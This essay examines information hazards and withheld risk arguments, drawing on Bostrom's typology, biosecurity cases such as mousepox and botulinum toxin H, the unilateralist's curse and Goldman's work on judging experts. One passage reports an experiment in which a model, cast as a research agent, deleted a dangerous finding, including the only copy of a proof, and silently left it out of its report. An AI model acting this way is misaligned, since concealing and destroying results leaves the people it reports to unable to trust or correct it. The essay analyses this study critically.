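# Information hazards and withheld risk arguments: credibility and outside evaluation

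## What an information hazard is, and when a risk argument becomes one

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the concept in *Information Hazards* (2011) and catalogued its varieties, from the blueprint of a bomb to the spoiled ending of a film. The concept matters especially for warnings in which someone says that a catastrophe could happen but that they cannot explain how, because the explanation would help somebody cause it. Such warnings come from weapons research, biology, computer security and, more recently, AI. They may be true and important, but outsiders cannot check them in the usual way, by reading the argument and looking for mistakes.

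### The definition and its limits

The definition covers only true information, so misinformation is not an information hazard, however dangerous it is. Bostrom sets aside the harm that falsehoods do, such as a false assurance that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because the ways they hurt people are mostly obvious. A person who says "I can't explain, the explanation is an information hazard" is therefore also claiming that the explanation is correct, or at least that dangerous parts of it are. A listener who doubts that the feared event could happen has little reason to accept that the explanation is hazardous.

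An information hazard is a risk of harm, and the harm may never happen. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. There should still be some specific reason to expect harm. Where there is only a general sense that something might go wrong, the post suggests the term "potential information hazard", and it advises against calling all of biology, for example, an information hazard.

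Calling something an information hazard does not settle what anyone should do about it. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers. When partial information causes the problem, he thinks the solution may be to release more. He grants that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He ends his paper with two opposed policies, a more selective pursuit of knowledge and a nearly unlimited freedom of inquiry, and does not choose between them. He observes that the strongest reason for unlimited freedom might itself be an information hazard, namely that convenient exceptions could weaken a fragile norm of truthful reporting.

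Part of the typology concerns how information reaches the person who might misuse it. In a *data hazard*, specific data are dangerous, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes just demonstrating that such a bomb is possible is enough.

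An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search many options for a good one. In Bostrom's example, defenders who constantly talk about viral attacks suggest to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Concealment can also draw attention. *Can knowledge hurt you*, a video script by Liu and Writer, describes a case from 1945. The second public edition of the Smyth report, the Manhattan Project's public account of its work, left out a few sentences that were in the first, and Soviet researchers inferred from the omission that the passage mattered.

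Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm that results. The type closest to catastrophe warnings is the *enemy hazard*, in which an enemy or potential enemy learns something that makes it stronger and so a greater threat. His main example is military research. A country invents a weapon, the design is leaked or stolen by spies, and the weapon is later used against that country in a war. For this reason, he suggests, the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would favour adversaries less dependent on electronics. The two classifications overlap, so a stolen blueprint is both a data hazard and an enemy hazard. The full typology has about thirty types and also covers social norms, markets, states of mind, computer networks and technological progress in general.

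The breadth of Bostrom's definition causes some trouble. There are separate entries for trade secrets, which harm a firm when a rival learns them, embarrassing facts, which harm the person they embarrass, and spoilers, which harm only the person who hears them. A recipe for catastrophe, by contrast, endangers large numbers of people who may never have heard of it. Of the things that people might confuse with dangerous knowledge, only misinformation falls outside the definition altogether. A company that called its own blunder an information hazard would be within the definition but would mislead nearly everyone who heard it.

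### Two disputes over the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in July 2022 to how people use the short form "infohazard". He wanted it to mean only the stranger case of information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake. He worried that the word had picked up mystical connotations from that case, and that people would attach them to ordinary dangerous secrets. His example of such a secret was a hypothetical cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person and might even be worth something to them, but society would much prefer that nobody knew it. He called this collectively destructive information and settled on the word "exfohazard" for it, which Liu and Writer adopt.

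Some of the people who replied wanted to keep the word's existing meaning. They said that Bostrom's paper had already defined it and that the collective sense was more common and more important, so the new term should go to knowledge that harms the knower ("cognitohazard" was one candidate). Others suggested more new terms for the collective sense, or preferred plain English such as "recipe for destruction". One person went further than Yudkowsky and argued that a dishonest speaker can exploit the word's ambiguity, because it can technically mean "information I want suppressed" while casual listeners hear "information we should all want suppressed". Another participant answered that such a speaker would switch to whichever word currently sounded best. That seems right, and it limits what any change in vocabulary could achieve. The broad usage has survived. The *International AI Safety Report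 2026*, for example, defines information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share".

Jessica Taylor had made a more radical criticism in December 2021. She argued that the concept mostly marks a conflict of interests, and she rested this partly on a standard result in decision theory. Suppose an agent must choose an action *a*, whose utility *u* depends on facts the agent does not know, and suppose the agent may first observe some fact *o*. Then

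Σₒ P(*o*) · maxₐ E[*u* | *a*, *o*] ≥ maxₐ E[*u* | *a*].

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it looks first and then takes the best action given what it saw. The right side is its expected utility from the best action chosen without looking. Looking cannot be worse on average, because the agent can still act as it would have without looking. A particular true fact can still mislead it. So when learning something predictably hurts, either the learner falls short of ideal rationality, as people do with spoilers and temptations, or someone else with different interests is involved.

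Taylor also supported her view with a count, which opens her post. Of 33 types in Bostrom's paper, she classed 12 as plainly adversarial, found some possible or partial conflict in 9 more, and attributed most of the remaining 12 to human departures from the ideal. She admitted that counting examples proves little, since the selection could be biased, so she went on to the theoretical argument. She also tried to construct a hazard without conflict. Alice and Bob want to meet at a café, cannot communicate, and know of only one. If both learn of a second café that is about as good, they may end up in different places. The case works only if the two cafés are nearly equal, and Taylor took this fragility as support for her view. She concluded that, in practice, talk of infohazards is evidence of a conflict, possibly a concealed one. Cult leaders, for example, may withhold information from followers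 "for their own good", including the information followers would need to test that claim. A more recent paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), raises a similar worry, that an exception for infohazards could become "a cover for selective opacity" if nobody specifies who decides and by what criteria.

Yudkowsky replied to Taylor that information A hides from B because B would gain and A would lose is already called a "secret". He thought a technical term was worth having for the rarer case where true knowledge harms the person who has it, or a group whose members all have it. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition does include secrets, and that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, also used the term for dangerous technological secrets. Another point from the discussion was that people with the same aims but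 different starting beliefs, especially beliefs that are hard to test, can have much the same reasons to keep things from each other as people whose aims conflict. In a separate discussion, one participant thought the new element in the concept was secrecy out of impartial concern for humankind, a motive foreign to an academic culture where researchers hide things mainly for selfish reasons.

Someone warning of a catastrophe can accept Taylor's main point, that there is a conflict between people who might cause the catastrophe and everyone else. A public explanation would reach both groups. But a listener can't tell from the term "information hazard" whether this is the only conflict, or whether the speaker also has a private interest in not being checked.

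### The parts of a risk argument

A risk argument has a *conclusion* (that some harm could happen), a *mechanism* (how it would happen), *evidence* that the mechanism would work, and usually a *probability estimate*. The argument becomes an information hazard when publishing one of these parts would give somebody a better chance of causing the harm. The dangerous part is often the mechanism, as people tend to assume, but it can easily be one of the others.

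The organiser of a village treasure hunt buries a prize in the park, and two hundred people follow clues to find it. Mara, a helper, concludes that someone could ruin the day by finding the prize without the clues. The mechanism is that freshly dug turf shows as a pale patch from the top of the church tower. Her evidence is a photograph she took from the tower, and she estimates a one in three chance that some entrant will spoil the hunt this way.

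If the tower is open to visitors, the mechanism is hazardous, and so is the photograph, because it shows where the prize is. If the vicar locks the tower for the day, the mechanism becomes harmless because nobody can use it, but the photograph still shows the spot. If the tower stays open and the organiser moves the prize, leaving the old hole as it was, the photograph shows only an empty hole and Mara could safely pin it to the church door. The mechanism is still just as hazardous, because the new hole also has a pale patch.

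The conclusion that a shortcut exists is harmless in a village where everybody already assumes that treasure hunts have shortcuts. But if nobody there has thought of it, and the tower is the only high point for miles, a bored teenager might need only the conclusion to work out the shortcut. The conclusion is then an idea hazard, and revealing the mechanism would add very little to it. The estimate can also become hazardous, even though a prankster learns almost nothing from a single "one in three". If Mara publishes estimates for every hunt in the county, with one in three for this hunt and one in fifty for all the others, she creates an attention hazard. Everybody already knew that people can spoil treasure hunts, but now the prankster also knows which one to visit.

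The parts of a real risk argument also differ in how hazardous they are to share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records participants' suggestion that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which may be more sensitive. For AI's effect on chemical and biological risks, much of the difficulty lies in the evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a study of how much an AI system helps people develop a weapon could be harmful to publish and might break the law, so researchers often measure how much the system helps with similar but harmless laboratory work. These results can be published, but they are less direct evidence of how much the system would help someone develop a weapon.

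### Credibility without evaluability

A withheld argument is a risk argument whose conclusion is public but whose mechanism or evidence is not, typically because the claimant fears the missing part would help an attacker. The withholding is *declared* if the claimant tells the audience that something is missing, and *silent* otherwise. For example, on 2 December 2026 three US government bodies warned that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use, but did not identify the methods or the discoveries (Eurasia Review, *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, 2026).

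Two properties of such a claim are easily confused. *Evaluability* is how far people other than the claimant can test the argument. *Credibility* is how much a particular listener should believe the claim, based on the evidence they have.

Suppose Mara tells the organiser only that a shortcut exists. He cannot test this because he does not know where to look, and he would learn little from searching the park and finding nothing. But he has good reason to believe her, because she has warned him about six earlier hunts, he found a real flaw each time, and she gains nothing from a false alarm. A visitor who has never met Mara has much less reason to believe her, so the claim is credible to the organiser but not yet to the visitor, even though it is equally hard for both of them to evaluate.

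The opposite combination is also possible. If a rival publishes a complete argument that anyone can find the prize with a hazel rod, every entrant can test it, and the claim will have no credibility once they have dug for an afternoon and found nothing.

It is normal to believe things one cannot check, as most people do when they accept the distance to the sun on someone else's word. But astronomers who had no part in the original measurement can repeat it and would gladly announce an error, so the claim can be evaluated even if most people who believe it could never do so themselves. The organiser can rely only on Mara's record, which exists because he was able to check her earlier warnings.

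## The case for withholding, premise by premise

Someone who refuses to explain a mechanism can usually still explain the refusal. The case for withholding has four premises:

1. Someone who would misuse the mechanism could hear it.
2. They do not already have it and would not soon find it.
3. It would help them more than it would help defenders.
4. No safer partial version would serve.

If all four premises are true, the claimant should withhold the mechanism. If one is false, the case fails or at least weakens. Claimants are rarely certain of any of them. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That could still be enough to justify withholding, because wrongly disclosing the mechanism may do far more harm than wrongly withholding it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues,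 2018) argues that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more cautious, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

One case is a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who wanted a way to control mouse populations. It described a mousepox virus they had altered, which killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, an eradicated disease that killed about 30% of the people it infected, and some feared that someone might alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government thought it safer to publish. Critics thought the paper should never have appeared, because information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger people.

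### Who could hear it

Anyone can read a published paper, so the mechanism will reach some people who would like to misuse it, but it is less clear whether they could. Lewis and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a large state, while a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Biological findings vary in who could use them. A rogue state might be able to use a finding that would be worthless to a terrorist who lacked the money, equipment or practical skill. Much of that skill is tacit: people learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. A sceptic can therefore argue that most people who want a catastrophe couldn't cause one, and that few of the states capable of it would want to.

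"Mostly" allows for important exceptions, though. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), a guide for newcomers to the field, cites the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to build biological weapons in the 1990s, and a 2022 US assessment that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons capabilities. The practical barriers can also fall, because information sometimes substitutes for a resource that an attacker lacks and techniques get cheaper. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise judging a finding by how hazardous it is likely to become as well as by how hazardous it is now.

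The historical evidence that hostile people listen is a problem for anyone who issues a warning but withholds the mechanism, because the warning alone can attract hostile interest. According to a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, the group took an interest in biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to produce. Japan started its biological weapons programme after states renounced such weapons in the Geneva Protocol, because the renunciation suggested that Western powers thought the weapons were useful. Both are examples of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and withholding a mechanism would have made no difference.

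### Rediscovery and the cost of publishing early

Skilled adversaries are more likely to find the mechanism on their own. If the only plausible misusers are a few highly skilled organisations, Lewis and colleagues think people can share an easily discovered hazard fairly widely, because those organisations probably know it already and defenders may benefit. If there are many unskilled misusers, most of them may never reach even an easy insight without help. When an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, publishing one is less dangerous the more of the others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to publish.

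In the mousepox case, another group at the same Australian institution said the result was predictable and the researchers should not have attempted the work. If the result was predictable, a competent weapons programme could have predicted it too, and secrecy would have kept the idea only from less competent people. But a prediction leaves some doubt about whether the alteration works, and a published experiment removes most of it.

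The possibility that others will rediscover a hazard can also be a reason to publish. The Australian government worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. A public warning would help these careless but well-meaning people, who would have no reason to look for a secret one.

It is tempting to conclude that publishing something does no harm if somebody will discover it anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian have an example that shows what is wrong with this. Let *R* be the chance of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of *R* and that will become widely known in exactly ten years if nobody mentions it now. Left alone, the world spends 20 of the 30 years exposed to the design. If someone publishes it today, the world spends all 30 years exposed. Assuming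 that risk is proportional to exposure time, the design's contribution rises from 0.05*R* to

0.05*R* × 30/20 = 0.075*R*.

The total risk therefore rises by 0.025*R*, or 2.5% of its original size. Bakerlee and Alexanian mistakenly call this 2.5 percentage points, but their 5% is a share of the risk, not a probability. If *R* were 10%, publication would raise it to 10.25%. That extra 1 in 400 chance of a global catastrophe is still a lot for one publication to cause.

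The example assumes that nobody secretly has the design during the first ten years. If a state programme already has it, withholding it helps less. The example also treats every year as equally risky. If the necessary techniques are getting cheaper, the early years may be safer than the later ones, and publishing early then adds less than 50%.

The most important assumption is that no defence ever arrives. Suppose instead that defenders could build a complete defence within four years of learning about the design. Publishing today would then expose the world for four years. Waiting for the rediscovery would also expose it for four years, only later. If the discoverer tells only the defenders today, and they keep the secret, the defence is ready six years before the rediscovery and the world is never exposed. On these assumptions, early publication adds exposure compared with silence only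 if the defence takes more than 20 years or is impossible. But it is worse than a successful private warning even when the defence is quick.

In a real case, nobody knows when someone else will rediscover a withheld idea. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that some ideas emerge surprisingly late. Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, although the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought it obvious once he had heard it. The wait can therefore be long, but this example doesn't show that long waits are typical, and some famous discoveries, such as calculus, were nearly simultaneous.

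### Attackers, defenders and the missing patch

Computer security has a strong tradition of openness about flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the company that makes the software, the company writes a fix, and the researcher then publishes. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry, and publication gives users a reason to install the fix. This works because the company can fix the program once and send the fix to every machine that runs it.

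Bakerlee and Alexanian say that software flaws can usually be patched with some effort, but that specific flaws in biological systems will often be vastly harder to patch. Nobody can issue a patch for the human immune system. If a virus can get past a vaccine, somebody has to develop a new vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and distribute it, while an attacker with the right skills can start work the day the paper comes out. The important difference is how long a fix takes, so the same problem arises with some software, such as that in old industrial equipment that its owners can't easily update.

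But defenders cannot prepare for a threat they have never heard of. Some experts thought the mousepox paper helped their field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues also report the view that a free flow of knowledge may be essential for finding out which threats are real, and that censorship only drives worrying research underground. When the discoverers of a supposed new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence, they limited who could work on a treatment. Dangerous flu mutations can also arise naturally, and keeping them secret hampers the people watching for them in wild birds.

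Bakerlee and Alexanian answer that the details often wouldn't change what defenders ought to do. Cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and vaccine technology that manufacturers can quickly adapt would help against a wide range of diseases. This is plausible as a general policy, but the mousepox result is a partial exception because it gave planners a reason to want drugs as well as vaccine.

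The answer also creates a difficulty for anyone who warns the public but withholds the mechanism. If the missing details would not change which defences people should build, the warning can mainly change how much they spend on them. How much they should spend depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and outsiders have trouble checking that estimate without knowing the mechanism.

Lewis and colleagues suggest comparing what a finding would do for good and bad actors in the most worrying scenarios. For mousepox, the worst case was the deliberate release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, which they regard as a threat to human civilisation. They thought the paper gave a motivated attacker a fairly large part of what they would need. They conclude that reasons for disclosure such as raising the alarm "may have to clear a higher bar" here, but don't say whether the mousepox paper cleared it.

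### Partial versions

A claimant who wants to withhold a mechanism has to rule out the many options between silence and full publication. Lewis and colleagues recommend whichever form of disclosure leaves bad actors at the greatest disadvantage to good ones, and they reject the idea of a single scale from openness to secrecy. The claimant could vet who gets access to the information, or publish a discovery without pointing out how people might misuse it. Using technical language and leaving out practical know-how would also make misuse somewhat harder. Each of these measures has drawbacks.

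Bakerlee and Alexanian think it will sometimes be right to share hazardous information with a small number of people who could develop countermeasures. For open discussion, they suggest an imaginary respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate, the contagiousness of measles and resistance to all current vaccines, with its biology left entirely unspecified. A hospital planner can learn a lot from this example without it showing anyone how to make the virus.

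Partial versions can fail because readers may work out the missing piece, especially as the scientific literature becomes easier to use. A public argument over whether to release a paper also reveals which approach the experts find most frightening. Small circles of trusted people are not fully safe either. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that vetting is hard and mention Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union.

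These problems are real, but they show only that partial disclosure has drawbacks. The claimant needs to show that every partial disclosure would be worse than saying nothing more. A claimant who has issued a public warning has already disclosed the conclusion without the mechanism, so they need a reason for stopping there rather than, for example, showing the mechanism to three outside experts. There may be a good reason, but "it's an information hazard" isn't one, because people share hazardous information with outside experts all the time.

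### The unilateralist's curse

Several people may know the same mechanism, and any one of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), in which each member of a well-meaning group can take an action that affects all the others. If each person acts on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value.

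Suppose that publishing a mechanism would be a mistake, that 20 people know it, and that each of them independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With five people it would be 23%, and with 50 people 92%, even though each person is as careful as before. Bakerlee and Alexanian likewise point out that if 24 people have thought of something dangerous and kept quiet, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly.

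These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all 20 people relied on the same analysis, they would all be wrong whenever it was, and the chance of a wrong publication could still be 5%. The figures also depend on how many people must support publication. If two of the 20 had to support it, the chance of a wrong publication would drop from 64% to about 26%. If a majority had to, the chance would be less than one in a billion.

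Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Members of the group can discuss the decision or follow a rule that leaves it to the group. Someone who cannot consult the others can still adjust their own judgement. If a finding looks easy to make but nobody has published it, that is some evidence that others found it and chose not to publish.

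A similar error can occur in favour of secrecy when everyone has a veto. Suppose that publication would be right, and that each of the 20 people independently has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing it. If any of them may publish alone, the mechanism stays secret only if all 20 make the mistake, which practically never happens. If each has a veto, the chance that somebody blocks publication is again 64%. A norm that nobody should publish without a consensus comes close to giving everyone a veto, so it protects against wrong publication but makes wrong secrecy more likely.

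Shared attitudes can have the same effect without any formal veto. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise people to consult others before acting, ideally senior members of the biosecurity community. This is sensible, but many people join that community because they worry about misuse, and if they all lean towards caution, asking five is not much better than asking one. And when only one person knows the mechanism, no other discoverer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold it.

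Nobody can take back a mechanism published by mistake, which is a good reason to lean towards silence when in doubt. A mechanism withheld by mistake can still be published later, but until then the people who would object don't know it exists, and they cannot get back the years they might have spent on a defence.

### Declared and silent withholding

A person who withholds the mechanism must also choose whether to tell anyone that something is missing. According to Lewis and colleagues, stories circulated after the mousepox paper about other researchers who had got surprising and possibly dangerous results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. It is hard to know how many of these stories are true, because a researcher who does this successfully leaves very little evidence.

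Silence of this kind makes the unilateralist's curse harder to deal with. The twenty-fifth discoverer doesn't know that 24 others decided against publishing, and can't ask them why. Such silence also doesn't help the well-meaning group that the Australian government worried about, which might find the same result by accident.

An experiment from November 2026 tested how AI systems make this choice. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave four models the role of an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could reach in a lifetime. The models were GPT-5.6 and Astra from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation, the report was the only message it could send, and reports often leaked to the military.

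Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. Each field had eight main findings, five of them dual-use, meaning that people could use them for good or harm. No prompt called a finding dangerous or mentioned weapons or misuse, so the model had to recognise the hazard itself. One of the mathematical findings was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

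GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when the prompt said that reports leaked to the military. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the finding and did not report it. If both figures cover the same episodes, it left the finding out without deleting it in another 36%. In one mathematics episode, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and then reported only the ordinary results. The other three models rarely deleted the finding, and whenever they did, they said so in the report.

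This difference matters to the organisation that receives the reports. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has found something dangerous, and then receives a report with no mention of a dangerous finding. If the agent omits such findings 93% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.4%, so the organisation has learned almost nothing. If the agent always mentions either the finding or its deletion, the same report brings the chance close to zero. A note that the agent has deleted a result is enough for this, so the organisation does not need to see the proof.

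The experiment is weaker evidence about what AI agents would do in real research. The models only read in a prompt that they had made a discovery, and they may have suspected a test. The scenario also gave them much of the case for withholding. The report could leak to a hostile reader, no human could rediscover the result in a lifetime, and the models had only a single report to write, so they could not warn someone in private. An agent with a secure channel to a responsible person might behave quite differently. The percentages also come from one basic scenario, so they are not estimates of how often these models hide things in general.

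Silent withholding is sometimes justified. If the conclusion is itself an idea hazard, then even saying "I have found a fast way to factor large numbers, but I won't say how" gives away too much. The claimant can still tell someone in private. The physicist Leo Szilard, whom Kezin and colleagues use as their historical example, worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and filed a secret patent the following year, which put the idea on record without making it public.

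## Evaluability: what outsiders can no longer check

If outsiders can read a risk argument, they can find mistakes, notice assumptions the author made without realising it, compare the risk with others and work out defences. When the argument leaves out the mechanism behind the risk, some of this work stops and the rest gets harder.

When an author withholds the mechanism behind a risk, outsiders can no longer find most of the mistakes in the argument, and even careful authors make many. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* which found that roughly 11% of the statistical results were wrong, largely because of rounding and copying errors. Readers can catch such errors only if the paper prints the numbers, and an author who leaves out the mechanism usually has to leave out its numbers too.

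Hidden assumptions are harder to find because the author doesn't know they are there. Before physicists switched on a large particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, they argued that it could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Moon and the visible stars are still there. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held. The experts had missed the gap, but two outsiders could find it because the argument was public.

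The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test worked in secret. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Outsiders might have missed the error too, since openness does not guarantee that errors are caught. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans have 48 chromosomes (they have 46), although other laboratories were free to count again.

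Withholding a dangerous method hides only the assumptions about how the method works. If a claimant says that a secret method would be deadly because hospitals would run out of ventilators, outsiders can still check how many ventilators hospitals have.

Outsiders can still compare risks if the claimant publishes a probability and says how bad the harm would be. But the comparison can go wrong when several claimants withhold their mechanisms. Suppose two research groups each warn of a secret mechanism with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 4% if the mechanisms are separate but 2% if they are the same, and a government that hears only the conclusions can't tell which.

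Defenders can still take general precautions, but they cannot find out whether a particular treatment works against a threat they are not allowed to examine, as happened with botulinum toxin H.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. For decades scientists knew of seven types, A to G, and the US government stockpiled antitoxins in case of a terrorist attack. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported finding an eighth type in a sample from a sick baby. They called it type H and said the available antitoxins did not neutralise it.

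The team published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the toxin's genetic sequence, in case somebody used it to make a weapon. The journal normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database. Its editors said they made an exception because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against type H.

According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), one of the journal's reviewers had advised the team to wait a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publish everything, including the sequence. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately would be too risky, but thought that a paper without it had little value for medicine or biodefence. The virologist Ron Fouchier made a similar objection in Scientific American, and added that other laboratories could not use the papers to recognise the strain. The magazine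 also reports the reply that even a little information was important for diagnosing, treating and controlling botulism.

The dispute was about the bacteria as well as the sequence, because Arnon withheld both. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked him for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from several federal agencies, who wanted to test existing antitoxins and experimental vaccines against it. That September an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon, saying he was ready to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious vulnerability. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

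Researchers outside the government had no more success. Andreas Rummel, who studied the toxin in Germany, repeatedly asked for the sequence. He says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, which he took to mean that Iranian scientists might misuse the sequence. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a weapon, and suspected that type H might be a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had worked on botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that some of the experiments were not decisive and that other laboratories could not evaluate the discovery without access to the materials.

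Within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice, and studies with nerve cells supported this finding. Type H appeared to be a natural hybrid of two known types. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported these results in December 2014. That same month, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence. They knew of the CDC's early results, which made publication look less risky.

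Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory, offered a guess about why the first tests had gone wrong. She told the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker than the licensed product in her own tests. If she is right, the team had unknowingly assumed that their antitoxin was as good as the one in the stockpile. They could have reread their own papers many times without noticing this assumption, but a second laboratory exposed it just by using a different product.

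But the word "unfounded" in NPR's headline is too strong. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), which Arnon co-authored, reports that existing antitoxin is far less potent against this toxin than against ordinary type A. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* likewise calls the case "a complicated story". The discoverers were wrong that available antitoxins could not neutralise the toxin, but they had found something unusual that defenders needed to know about.

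The editors withheld the sequence mainly because they believed no antitoxin worked, and the secrecy kept others from discovering that one did. If Arnon had sent the strain to the CDC when it first asked, the CDC could probably have tested it before the papers appeared, and the editors would have lost their main reason for withholding the sequence.

But this is a weak argument for publishing dangerous information, because the CDC needed the strain and could get it without anyone putting the sequence on the internet. Federal rules already allowed vetted laboratories to share dangerous bacteria, and this is how the strain eventually reached other researchers. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the journal had been right to publish a warning without the sequence, but he objected to the delay in sharing the strain and to withholding the sequence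 even from researchers who could have received it in confidence. Lewis and colleagues think the balance may favour at least limited disclosure here, partly because they regard the worst case as a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe. The balance might be different if the worst case were more severe.

One case can't show how often withheld claims are wrong. A second laboratory was eventually able to test this claim and found it partly wrong, but a withheld claim that nobody outside the original team ever examines can't be counted as right or wrong.

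### Judging the person instead of the argument

A listener who can't check an argument can still ask whether the person making it is likely to be right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

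Goldman's novice lacks the training to judge the question directly. When a claimant withholds the mechanism, trained people are in much the same position. Johnson could see that the published experiments were not decisive, but despite his 30 years in the field he could not say whether type H was really new. Outsiders may also have no second expert to compare with the first, because potential critics have not seen the mechanism.

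Goldman thinks an argument can justify a novice's belief directly or indirectly. The justification is *direct* if the novice can judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion. Withholding the mechanism rules this out. The justification is *indirect* if the novice can't follow the details but sees one expert answer every objection while the other has no answers. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the first expert knows more.

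Withholding also undermines this second kind of evidence. A claimant with a good answer may have to say "I can't discuss that," which will look evasive. Critics can't rebut evidence they haven't seen, so a claimant can also look unbeaten without having faced a serious objection. Listeners therefore learn little from such a debate, whichever side seems to win.

Outsiders can usually check some statements, which Goldman calls *exoteric*. The Californian department had told the media that federal agencies asked it to withhold the sequence. NPR obtained internal emails under the state's public records law, and the department admitted that the agencies had made no such request. This removed an apparent endorsement of the secrecy by people who had seen more of the evidence, though it didn't show that the toxin was harmless.

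**Agreement.** More experts on one side seem to make that side more credible, but Goldman shows that they may add nothing. Suppose that one expert already believes a claim, and a second then agrees. The weight of the second opinion depends on the ratio

*r* = P(second agrees | first believes, claim true) / P(second agrees | first believes, claim false).

When a second expert agrees with the first, the listener multiplies the odds on the claim by *r*, the probability of that agreement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one believes, both probabilities are 1, so *r* = 1 and the odds stay the same. The odds also stay the same if the second expert agrees with the first 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true. Goldman calls such people *non-discriminating reflectors*.

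Suppose a listener who has heard the first expert thinks the claim is 50% likely, and the second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Then *r* = 4, and the second expert's agreement raises the listener's belief to 80%, whereas agreement from a thousand reflectors would leave it at 50%.

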